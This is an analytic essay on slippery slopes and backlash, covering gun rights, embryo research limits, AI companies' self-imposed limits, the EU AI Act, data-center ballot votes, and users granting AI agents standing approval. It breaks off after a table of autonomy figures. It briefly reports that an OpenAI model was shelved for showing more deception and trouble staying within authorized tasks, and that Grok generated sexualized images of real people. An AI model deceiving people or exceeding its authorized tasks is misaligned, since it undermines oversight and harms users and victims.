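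On the day the Senate passed the act, the Supreme Court issued a decision that supported Volokh's warning more than his hope. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, it struck down New York's century-old rule that people who wanted to carry a handgun in public must show a special need. The majority also told judges to uphold gun laws only if they fit the country's historical tradition, which put many other controls in doubt. In 2024, however, the Court upheld a ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders, by eight votes to one.

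Gun owners had reasons not to feel reassured by *Heller*. One new justice could have reversed the five-to-four ruling, and in 2016 the NRA campaigned against Hillary Clinton partly by warning about the judges she would appoint. The ruling also left open whether governments could ban semi-automatic rifles. And the threat it removed, a handgun ban, may already have been small in most of the country, since Gallup found that support for one had fallen from 60% in 1959 to about 30% by 2007. Opposition might have been even stronger without *Heller*, but there is no clear evidence since 2008 that the ruling made modest controls easier to pass.

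### How entrenched limits give way

*Heller* also shows that entrenching a text can do little to protect a settled reading of it. For most of the twentieth century, federal judges had connected the Second Amendment with service in a militia. Amending the text would have required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but five justices changed the settled reading without an amendment. *Radical Constitutional Change* (Prakash and Sunstein 2025) describes several periods in American history when people discarded apparently settled constitutional principles as mistaken or even illegitimate. Rizzo and Whitman argue that vague wording is the weak point of constitutional limits, because a skillful advocate can change a rule while claiming merely to apply it.

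Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, argued that entrenching a law against formal amendment makes changes to it smaller as well as rarer. Suppose a tax rate is 1% and three legislators would prefer 2%, 10% and 20%. Under majority rule, the second and third can raise it to 10%. If the law requires unanimity, they also need the first legislator, who will accept only a rate below 3%.

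Gilbert then supposed that the legislators' preferences kept moving in the same direction. The table continues the example, assuming that each legislator's ideal rises by one point per round and that, under unanimity, they always agree on the first legislator's ideal.

| Round | Ideal rates | Rate under majority rule | Rate under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 10%, 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 3%, 11%, 21% | 11% | 3% |
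| 3 | 4%, 12%, 22% | 12% | 4% |
| 9 | 10%, 18%, 28% | 18% | 10% |

The law changes in every round under either rule, but under unanimity it always lags far behind what the middle legislator wants. Gilbert called this entrenchment failure because the law is neither stable nor popular. But unanimity also delays a 10% tax from the first round to the ninth, so someone who dreads that tax may not consider the rule a failure if they value the delay enough.

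An entrenched law can change a lot at once if legislators' preferences shift suddenly rather than gradually. Suppose the rate is 2% and the three legislators' ideal rates suddenly become 9%, 17% and 27%. The first legislator would now prefer any rate between 2% and 16% to the current one, so the rate can rise to nearly 16% even if all three must agree. Entrenchment protects best against a sudden majority that lacks someone whose consent the rule requires.

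The evidence for Gilbert's theory is suggestive. In American states where citizens can propose laws, conflicting proposals sometimes appear on the same ballot. Gilbert and a co-author found 37 cases in which they could tell which proposal was closer to the existing law. The closer proposal got more votes in 24 of them, compared with the 18 or 19 expected by chance. In Texas, where tax exemptions for disabled veterans' homes needed constitutional amendments, voters approved one in 2007 and extensions in 2011, 2013 and 2015. On Gilbert's account, the amendment rule may have divided one change into four, though an opponent could call the sequence a slippery slope.

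Similar amendment rules can also produce very different results. Alabama and Japan have similar requirements, but Alabama amended its constitution about eight times a year, while Japan's, when Gilbert wrote, had not changed since the 1940s. Gilbert suggested that Alabamans may agree with each other more, which makes a large majority easier to assemble. Versteeg and Zackin, who studied national and American state constitutions, disputed the common view that entrenching broad principles is a central purpose of constitutions. Putting a limit in a constitution therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be hard to change.

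Large changes remain possible when people bargain over several subjects at once. A voter who would never accept a big move on religious rights by itself may accept it in exchange for a change in education policy. Gilbert cited France, where a minor constitutional reform in 1954 failed to fix the paralysis of the Fourth Republic, but an entirely new constitution succeeded in 1958. This complicates the case for coupled deals, because a trade can settle a dispute but can also let people move a limit that they could not have moved by itself.

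### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Williams discussed a "horrible result" argument about research on human embryos left over from in vitro fertilization. The fear was that governments might allow experiments for a short period, then for longer ones, until scientists were experimenting on developed embryos. The usual safeguard has been a limit of 14 days after fertilization.

An American government advisory board proposed the 14-day limit in 1979. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock endorsed it in 1984, and in 1990 Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for longer. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, the number was chosen because the "primitive streak" appears at around day 14, marking the start of the structure that will become the brain and spinal cord. This is also about the last point at which an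 embryo can split into twins, so some people regard it as the beginning of a distinct individual.

The limit therefore had a reason behind it and was easy to check. It may also have helped to make the research legal. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for the principle of a bill to ban it, though the bill never became law. Five years later MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. Scientists had campaigned hard in between, so the limit was not the only cause, but it gave hesitant MPs an alternative to a ban or no rule at all. Volokh's argument about rights has the same form, except that here the limit made a permission possible.

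For the next 25 years, the limit barely constrained researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for much more than nine days. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that in 2016 one team in the United States and another in Britain grew embryos for close to 14 days and then stopped. British law required the British team to stop, but the American team was following only an international norm. This is some evidence that a fixed limit can hold, at least briefly, without being entrenched.

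Pressure to move the line followed within a few years. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists follow in many countries, removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work. The Dutch Health Council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024, though neither recommendation could change the law by itself. Both bodies gave up one conspicuous stopping place for another, choosing 28 days rather than 15 or 16, as Schelling's account would suggest.

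In support of extending the limit, *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* argued that an embryo in a laboratory has no potential to become a person after day 14, because researchers must destroy it. It also noted a view that the limit began as a practical compromise and acquired moral significance only later. If that view is right, the limit became harder to change as people grew used to it, even though the law stayed the same.

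The 14-day limit is harder to change because it has been used as a reassurance. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* observed that supporters of embryo research had often pointed to the limit when critics raised the slippery slope, so changing it might damage public confidence in regulation generally. But it also argued that moving a limit once does not prove that the slope is slippery. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* noted that philosophers widely criticize slippery slope arguments about embryos for their lack of empirical evidence. The years before 2016 provide little such evidence, because researchers could not yet keep embryos alive long enough to test the limit.

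### Limits that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies have also set limits on the use of their technology, and loosened some of them when demand arrived. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the U.S. military. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list and instead promised "appropriate human oversight." Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

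Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Management could remove it without anyone else's consent, and the main consequence was criticism from employees and human-rights groups. The pledge was also narrower than it looked, because it covered technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, which left room for selling general computing services to armed forces. By 2025 military demand for AI was far stronger than in 2018, and rival companies were competing to meet it.

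Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept two limits under much heavier pressure. It had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, but it barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other defense contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

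Anthropic could have dropped both exclusions in a day, so they were not formally entrenched. They held because the company's leaders were willing to accept the consequences, and perhaps because backing down publicly would have hurt its reputation with customers and staff. In a statement explaining the refusal to drop them, chief executive Dario Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was not reliable enough. The reliability objection will weaken as AI improves.

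One company's refusal also does little to restrict a customer who can buy elsewhere. Within hours of the government's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits, but critics argued that these mostly restated existing law. If the next step is military use of AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, the least restrictive capable supplier sets the effective limit.

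Competition has also weakened companies' safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Like the 14-day limit, this commitment was easy to keep while the dangerous abilities were still out of reach. In May 2025, days before it first applied its stricter security standard to a new model, the company narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers continued. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

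These frameworks are easy to amend. Anthropic can change its framework with its board's approval, and OpenAI's leadership can revise its own. Publishing them makes them slightly harder to change, because outsiders compare each version with the last and ask why it changed. A clause that depends on what rivals do may be sensible, but it is not a fixed limit, because nobody can know in advance where it will set the limit.

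Company standards can still block a release. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

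OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is better evidence than a framework that has never stopped anything. But it is still a mild test. The company did not go without a new model for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI might also have held back the earlier model for commercial reasons, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and that failed a safety standard they did not care about.

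### The European Union's list of banned practices

Laws are hard for companies to change. The EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025, including scoring people on social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or students. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

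To remove a practice from the list of banned practices, the European Commission has to propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments have to agree. The EU makes most of its laws this way, so the list is no harder to change than other EU legislation, though it is considerably harder to change than a company's policy. Under the act, "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are legal but come with duties including testing and record-keeping. The Commission can change parts of the high-risk list by itself unless Parliament or the governments object.

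In 2026 a single EU law, the Digital Omnibus, extended the bans on AI uses and delayed the duties for high-risk systems. After a wave of AI-made sexual images of real people, the law banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. It also postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

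The two decisions went in opposite directions because the pressure behind them was very different. Few reputable companies wanted to sell nudification apps or social scoring, so a ban had hardly any organized opponents. The high-risk duties would have cost thousands of businesses money, and the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were not ready. Under strong pressure, Parliament and the governments agreed to delay those duties. The bans survived and even grew, but this is little evidence of how they would fare if an industry or several governments wanted one removed.

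Police use of face recognition, which many governments wanted, comes closest to such a case. The act prohibits the police from using it to identify people in public places in "real time", but makes exceptions for finding certain missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in a fixed list of serious crimes. Each use generally needs approval from a court or an independent authority, and each country must pass its own law to allow such uses. The act does not cover national security.

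Because of these exceptions, advocates of wider use can propose adding a crime to the list, describe a search as a matter of national security, or delay running the images through the software so that the search is no longer in real time. In an early test of the limits, Hungary's parliament in March 2025 banned events such as Budapest's Pride march and let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act, but whether it did depended partly on how quickly the police compared the images.

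## Backlash after a visible step

A fixed limit makes the next step (B) hard to take. A first step (A) can also make B harder by mobilizing more opponents. This backlash involves several separate events. People have to notice A. Opponents then have to gain something from it, such as members, money or votes. Finally, they have to use what they gained to defeat B or reverse A.

The process can stop at any of these points. Suppose there is an even chance that people notice A, an even chance that opponents who notice it grow stronger, and an even chance that stronger opponents defeat B. Backlash then stops B in only one case in eight, so evidence that A made people angry does not by itself show that it made B less likely.

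In Maine, opponents delayed a gay-rights law by about seven years and same-sex marriage by three, but stopped neither. In November 1995, voters narrowly rejected a measure against gay rights. Volokh cited a news report in which Karen Geraghty, who led a gay-rights group there, worried that passing a statewide gay-rights law so soon afterwards could galvanize opponents into repealing it. Legislators passed such a law in 1997, and voters repealed it in February 1998 by about 51% to 49%. Legislators passed another in 2005, and voters kept it. Legislators opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2009, but voters overturned that law in November, then approved same-sex marriage themselves in 2012.

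### Changing minds and mobilizing opponents

Opponents can grow stronger without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 60% of voters support A and 40% oppose it, and one in ten on each side cares enough to vote on the issue. Supporting A then wins a politician the votes of 6% of the electorate and loses 4%. If A's adoption triples the share of opponents who vote on the issue, supporting it still wins 6% but loses 12%. An opinion poll would show no change in support for A, but the politician now has a good reason to avoid B.

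Schraub's "simple" sticky slope, in which opponents of A recall their defeat to rally people against B, works mostly in this way. *Sticky Slopes* adds that the effect may be stronger if A caught opponents off guard. A's supporters also show their opponents that organizing works. But a bigger victory does not always provoke more resistance. The article cites the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, who argued that countermovements ignore a movement too weak to matter, mobilize against one that looks threatening, and break up if it becomes too powerful to fight.

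Winners may relax after a victory, as supporters of Prohibition and members of the NRA did. One explanation Volokh cited for why losers may mobilize more than winners is that people organize more readily against a threatened loss than for a possible gain. But winning can also energize a movement. When New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923, this first victory gave opponents of Prohibition "a tremendous psychological lift", according to a history Volokh quoted.

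American abortion politics is a recent case in which the losing side organized. Staggenborg wrote in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* that both sides had mobilized and neither showed signs of giving up. In June 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion. Supporters of abortion rights then won all six statewide votes on the subject that year, including those in conservative Kansas and Kentucky. These wins prevented some further restrictions, but about a dozen states still ban nearly all abortions.

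### The backlash thesis and its critics

The legal historian Michael Klarman developed the best-known version of the backlash thesis from *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Klarman argued that the ruling made race the dominant issue in southern politics and ruined the moderates who had avoided it. George Wallace lost the 1958 primary for governor of Alabama to a harsher segregationist, then won in 1962 by taking a harsher segregationist position himself.

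Politicians like Wallace were therefore in power when civil-rights protesters marched in Birmingham and Selma. Television showed the police attacking the marchers, northern opinion turned against segregation, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. If Klarman is right, the backlash against *Brown* made further desegregation less likely for about a decade and then more likely.

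The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg was more pessimistic. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), he argued that courts can rarely produce major social change without help from the other branches of government. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1.2% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. By 1972, after Congress had authorized the government to withhold money from segregated schools, the share was about 91%. He also doubted that *Brown* had done much to inspire the civil-rights movement, and warned that lawsuits can use up a movement's money while rousing its opponents.

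Klarman gave three reasons why court rulings might provoke more resistance than other steps. They draw attention to subjects that most people had ignored. They let opponents complain about outsiders or unelected judges. And they can force changes out of the order in which the public would have accepted them. Many white southerners objected more to integrated schools than to Black people voting, yet *Brown* put schools at the center of the conflict.

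Klarman applied the same argument to same-sex marriage. After Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled in favor of same-sex couples in 1993, Congress and more than 35 states passed laws against recognizing their marriages. After the highest court in Massachusetts legalized same-sex marriage in 2003, more than 25 states added bans to their constitutions. But Klarman thought the lawsuits had also brought same-sex marriage closer in some ways, by making people discuss it and making civil unions look moderate. The Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, so even the constitutional bans delayed it by little more than a decade.

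The law professors Robert Post and Reva Siegel replied to the thesis in 2007, arguing that conflict over court rulings is a normal part of how citizens shape the meaning of their constitution. They also argued that if judges avoid every ruling that might provoke resistance, people go without rights in the meantime. Siegel and others have also disputed the history. Opponents of legal abortion were already well organized before the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade*. In 1972 New York's legislature voted to repeal the state's liberal abortion law, which survived only because the governor vetoed the repeal.

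Opponents can also defeat a measure and still lose much of what they were fighting for. Congress sent the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination by governments, to the states in 1972. Opponents kept it three states short of ratification, but by then the Supreme Court had begun to strike down many laws that treated men and women differently. Siegel, in *Constitutional Culture, Social Movement Conflict and Constitutional Change*, called the result a "de facto ERA" and argued that the fight over the amendment had helped produce it.

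Post and Siegel's argument is mainly about whether judges should fear backlash. Conflict can be normal, even good for a constitution, and still make B less likely for years. Their historical point is a stronger objection to the thesis, because resistance that began before A cannot have been a reaction to it.

### Tests of backlash against gay rights

If backlash is a change in public opinion, researchers can test for it with an experiment. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) defined it as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion after an event that threatens the status quo. They randomly assigned Americans to read one of four invented news stories. In one, a court legalized same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another, the legislature did. The third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth was about gun control. Participants then reported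 how warmly they felt toward gay people, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much they cared about it.

*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) reports no sign of backlash among the experiment's 2,402 participants, including evangelical Christians and people who favored social hierarchies. With roughly 600 people per story, the experiment could probably have detected a fairly small average shift across all participants, but not within the smaller groups. The researchers surveyed a new sample in June 2013, just after two real Supreme Court rulings had favored same-sex couples, and again found no meaningful change.

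These tests measured opinion within days, so they are weak evidence about slower changes, although the researchers also checked longer-running surveys. Most states that banned same-sex marriage could also keep their bans after the 2013 rulings, so opponents there had not yet lost much.

Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues studied what happened when those states did lose, using about a million responses over 12 years to Project Implicit, a website where visitors take tests of bias. According to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019), anti-gay bias was already stable or falling before states legalized same-sex marriage, and afterwards it fell about twice as fast. In the 15 states that had not legalized same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, bias rose immediately after the ruling.

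This pattern fits the idea that people resist a change more when outsiders impose it. But visitors to the website were not a random sample of Americans, and the 15 holdout states were already more conservative. Many of the other states had not freely chosen same-sex marriage either, because judges had legalized it there. Hehman also acknowledged that falling bias might have helped produce the new laws. Other research mostly provides evidence against a backlash. The review *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* found that studies generally linked same-sex marriage to greater public support for gay people's rights.

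None of this rules out backlash by organized groups. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), Bishin and colleagues proposed that resistance to gay rights starts with leaders who already oppose them, rather than with a public that has turned against them. Their book *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2024) examined Iowa, which many people consider the textbook case. Iowa's Supreme Court unanimously legalized same-sex marriage in 2009, and the next year voters removed three of the seven justices after a campaign that relied heavily on out-of-state groups.

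The campaign unseated three justices, but same-sex marriage remained legal in Iowa. In 2012 a fourth justice who had joined the ruling kept his seat. If leaders produce backlash, the amount a step provokes depends partly on whether they expect to gain from a fight, and they might have found another cause if the court had ruled the other way.

### Wind turbines in Ontario

Elections give better evidence about the later stages because they measure votes rather than attitudes. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, studied the 2009 Green Energy Act in Ontario, Canada. The Liberal government guaranteed prices for renewable electricity and took away municipalities' power to refuse wind farms. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region, but more than 50 groups organized against the turbines, and 78 municipalities passed resolutions that had no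 legal effect.

Stokes compared how the Liberal vote changed between 2003 and 2011 in places with and without turbines, using data from 6,186 precincts of about 350 voters each. Ontario towns could not refuse turbines, so developers mostly built where the wind was strongest. Elsewhere, such a comparison is usually misleading because developers avoid places where they expect resistance. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where the turbines would go, which removes most of the influence of local politics, and got similar results.

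The Liberals' share of the vote fell by about 4% in precincts with a proposed turbine and 10% in those with a working one. The effect extended about three kilometers from the turbines. Most of it came from voters who switched parties rather than from new voters. The federal Liberal Party, which had no part in the policy, lost few votes in the same places, so Stokes concluded that voters knew which government to blame.

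The Liberals lost about 6,050 votes because of the turbines. Spread evenly over the 26 districts in the study, the loss was only about 230 votes per district, enough to change the result in very close races. But the government lost its majority by a single seat, and newspapers blamed the turbines. The government then placed an effective moratorium on new ones. A small number of votes can stop B if politicians believe those votes were decisive.

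The moratorium left the first step in place. By 2011 the province had signed contracts for about 5,500 megawatts of wind power, equivalent to about ten coal plants. The reversal came only after the 2018 election, when the winning Progressive Conservatives canceled more than 750 renewable-energy contracts and repealed the act, which they had blamed for high electricity prices.

Turbines do not always have this effect. In the United States, researchers estimated that each additional 100 megawatts of wind power increased the Democrats' share of the local vote by about 1.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that wind farms bring rent and tax revenue to rural areas. Another is that American local governments can often refuse wind farms, so they may end up where people mind them less.

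### When backlash occurs

The political scientist Eric Patashnik has tried to explain why some policies provoke backlash and others do not. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik 2019) defines backlash as mobilization that targets a policy, weakens its supporters, and makes it less likely to last or expand. Backlash in this sense is close to a stabilizing mechanism, but it also includes attempts to reverse the first step.

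Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, classified 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic policy. The most articles appeared in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017 and 2016. Most of the 1960s articles concerned civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered subjects such as health care, trade and immigration. The count partly reflects journalists' choice of words, and newspapers write about backlash more often than about its absence.

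Patashnik (2023) argued in *Countermobilization* that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses or go further than the public will accept. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of the book, backlash in Patashnik's theory requires opponents to have a motive, the means to organize, and an opportunity to influence decisions. The book also covers policies that provoked little resistance, such as restoring welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions.

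A seat-belt rule from the 1970s met all three conditions. Federal regulators required new cars to have a device that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Every buyer of a new car noticed it, many hated it, and they could complain to their representatives. In 1974 Congress prohibited regulators from requiring the device. The first state law requiring people to wear seat belts came a decade later, though the backlash may not have caused the delay.

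SoRelle objected that Patashnik's definition of backlash covers a good deal of ordinary politics, such as patients campaigning against the cost of their health insurance. SoRelle would reserve the term for cases in which people fear a loss of status. The objection is reasonable, but the choice of definition matters little for predicting whether the next step happens, because an industry protecting its profits can block that step as effectively as voters who fear losing status.

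### Public concern about AI

Americans became more worried about AI as it spread, but worry and use did not rise together. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, and has separately asked whether they have ever used ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have used ChatGPT |
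|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Nearly all the increase in concern came in the few months after ChatGPT appeared, when fewer than one in five adults had tried it. Use then almost doubled while concern stayed level. Under the thermostat model, concern should have kept rising if people wanted less AI as they got more of it. Perhaps the publicity around the launch worried people more than the chatbot itself did, or perhaps the people who started using it became less worried while others became more worried.

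This concern had little visible effect on what companies released. OpenAI and its competitors brought out more capable models every year, including several in the second half of 2026. People worried about AI in general have no particular decision to oppose, and many also find it useful.

### Data centers on the ballot

People who live near a proposed data center have a decision they can oppose. Data centers, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI, use a lot of electricity. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review of industrial projects.

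*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed CNBC's count of ten states, while *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counted thirteen. The votes were far more one-sided than national elections usually are. Conserve Ohio, a local group, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

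These votes stopped some projects, at least in the places that voted. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Some Ohio towns rejected existing proposals, while others acted before any were made. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. The recall does not cancel the project, though new officials may try to block it.

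Texas has delayed data centers but has not banned them. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them, apparently because he feared losing votes. Six weeks later he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. Stanciuc said the plan would keep construction on hold until legislators adopted rules on property rights, air quality and the use of power and water. They can next do so in a session that ends in mid-2027. Companies had begun building some of the largest sites before the order, including one of 1,820 megawatts for Stargate, a project to supply OpenAI with computing power.

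Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of the country's planned capacity. The restrictions could affect that much, but much less may be lost, because some developers will move to other states or countries and others will accept new conditions. Stokes warned that successful resistance to wind farms could push them toward poorer and less organized communities, and the same could happen with data centers.

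The reasons people gave also limit what we can infer about AI from the votes. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) reported concern about electricity costs and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) described anger over utility bills and pollution. A company that built its own clean power supply and paid its own costs could address many of these complaints and still use the data center to train any AI system it liked.

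### The midterm elections

In the midterm elections on the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Democrats who had campaigned against the data-center boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

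The second figure probably overstates AI's importance. The question combined AI with data centers, and voters can call many issues major factors in the same poll. As Ruddock pointed out, statewide and national victories rarely depend on a single issue, and voters were also angry about prices and corruption. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news site Transformer in November 2026, AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

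The results suggest that the industry's money could not prevent a backlash. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent millions of dollars on races around the country, with little apparent effect. In Georgia, where electricity bills had become a major issue, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member commission that regulates utilities, giving them their first majority since 1996.

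So far, the elections have delayed some data centers but have not delayed any AI system. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine want to pause data center construction, but a pause would not affect what companies do with the computers they already have.

### Sexualized images and the European ban

A scandal over AI-generated images led to restrictions on one use of AI. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to make them appear nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly, where the victims could see them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

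The reaction was fast. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. X first restricted image editing to paying customers and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. European legislators went further and banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban took effect in December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

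The scandal probably caused the European ban, or at least brought it forward. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, made in November 2025 before the scandal, did not include a ban. But pressure was already growing elsewhere. The British government announced plans to ban nudification tools in December 2025, shortly before the Grok images began to spread.

In this case, backlash stopped one kind of product but had little effect on the rest of the technology. Grok remained available, and on January 12, during the scandal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the U.S. military would begin using Grok on its networks. The European law that banned nudification apps also postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, which had caused no comparable scandal.

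### Steps that few people see

Patashnik's three conditions help explain why data centers and sexualized images provoked much more resistance than other steps in AI. Neighbors of a data center can see it, expect to pay for it, and can vote on zoning. The women in the Grok images knew that someone had harmed them, and regulators knew which company to investigate. Regulators who suspend a robotaxi company's permit after a crash can also cite a visible event.

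Many steps that make AI more powerful have no such event. A company can train a more capable model, use it for its own research for months, and tell the public later or not at all. An office can let an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as email, send messages without an employee's approval for each one. Customers may never find out. Even people who notice may see only a small improvement in a product they already use.

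The possible harms are also harder to campaign against. If AI agents gradually take over decisions people used to make, the harm may be spread thinly across millions of people, and nobody can say in advance who will lose most. Stokes found the reverse in Ontario, where strong local opponents defeated a policy that most people mildly supported. With AI capabilities, the companies are the small, well-organized group, and most worried members of the public have little reason to spend time on the issue.

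Backlash might therefore stop many visible steps but have little effect on the steps that matter most. It could make matters worse if companies learn to avoid publicity. A developer that expects protests has a reason to build in remote places, release features gradually and say less about what its systems can do. There is little direct evidence so far that the protests have led AI companies to do this.

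Anger about data centers can still restrain AI. Training and running large models takes a lot of computing power, and a company that cannot get enough may have to delay a model or serve fewer customers. The effect depends on whether the company can build elsewhere or get more from the computers it has. If Texas and several other large states stopped construction for years, AI development could slow substantially, even though most of the people who voted for the restrictions were worried about their electricity bills.

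Public opinion has also begun to affect laws that apply to AI itself. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That September, California's governor signed a law, in effect since January 2026, that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. State legislators and safety groups had worked on these questions for years, so public opinion was only partly responsible. But Stanciuc noted that voters polled in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race, which is a concern separate from electricity prices.

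More laws may follow. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, and Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Senator Ed Markey also predicted a great many subpoenas for technology executives. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

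## What users do after granting an AI agent narrow permissions

Many of the less visible steps in AI happen on one person's computer, when someone decides what an agent may do there. An agent's permissions determine which files and accounts it can use, which actions it can take, and when it needs approval. A programmer might let a coding agent read everything in one project folder but require approval before it changes a file, installs software or runs a command. The programmer can usually approve an action once or allow every action of that kind from then on.

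Here the first step (A) is to use an agent but approve each of its actions. The next step (B) is standing approval, which lets the agent act without asking. People can give standing approval for some actions and not others, such as reading files but not deleting them, or for every action (full auto-approve).

Whether approving an agent's actions one at a time makes users more likely to give it standing approval depends on the alternative. Compared with not using an agent, it does so almost by definition, because nobody gives standing approval to an agent they don't use. A more useful comparison is with an agent that never asks. If companies offered only that kind, some cautious people would stay away, but others who would have been content to approve each action would accept standing approval on the first day.

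### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covered millions of interactions with the company's models, including those through its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. A "turn" in the table runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

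| Measure | New users, or autumn 2025 | Experienced users, or January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
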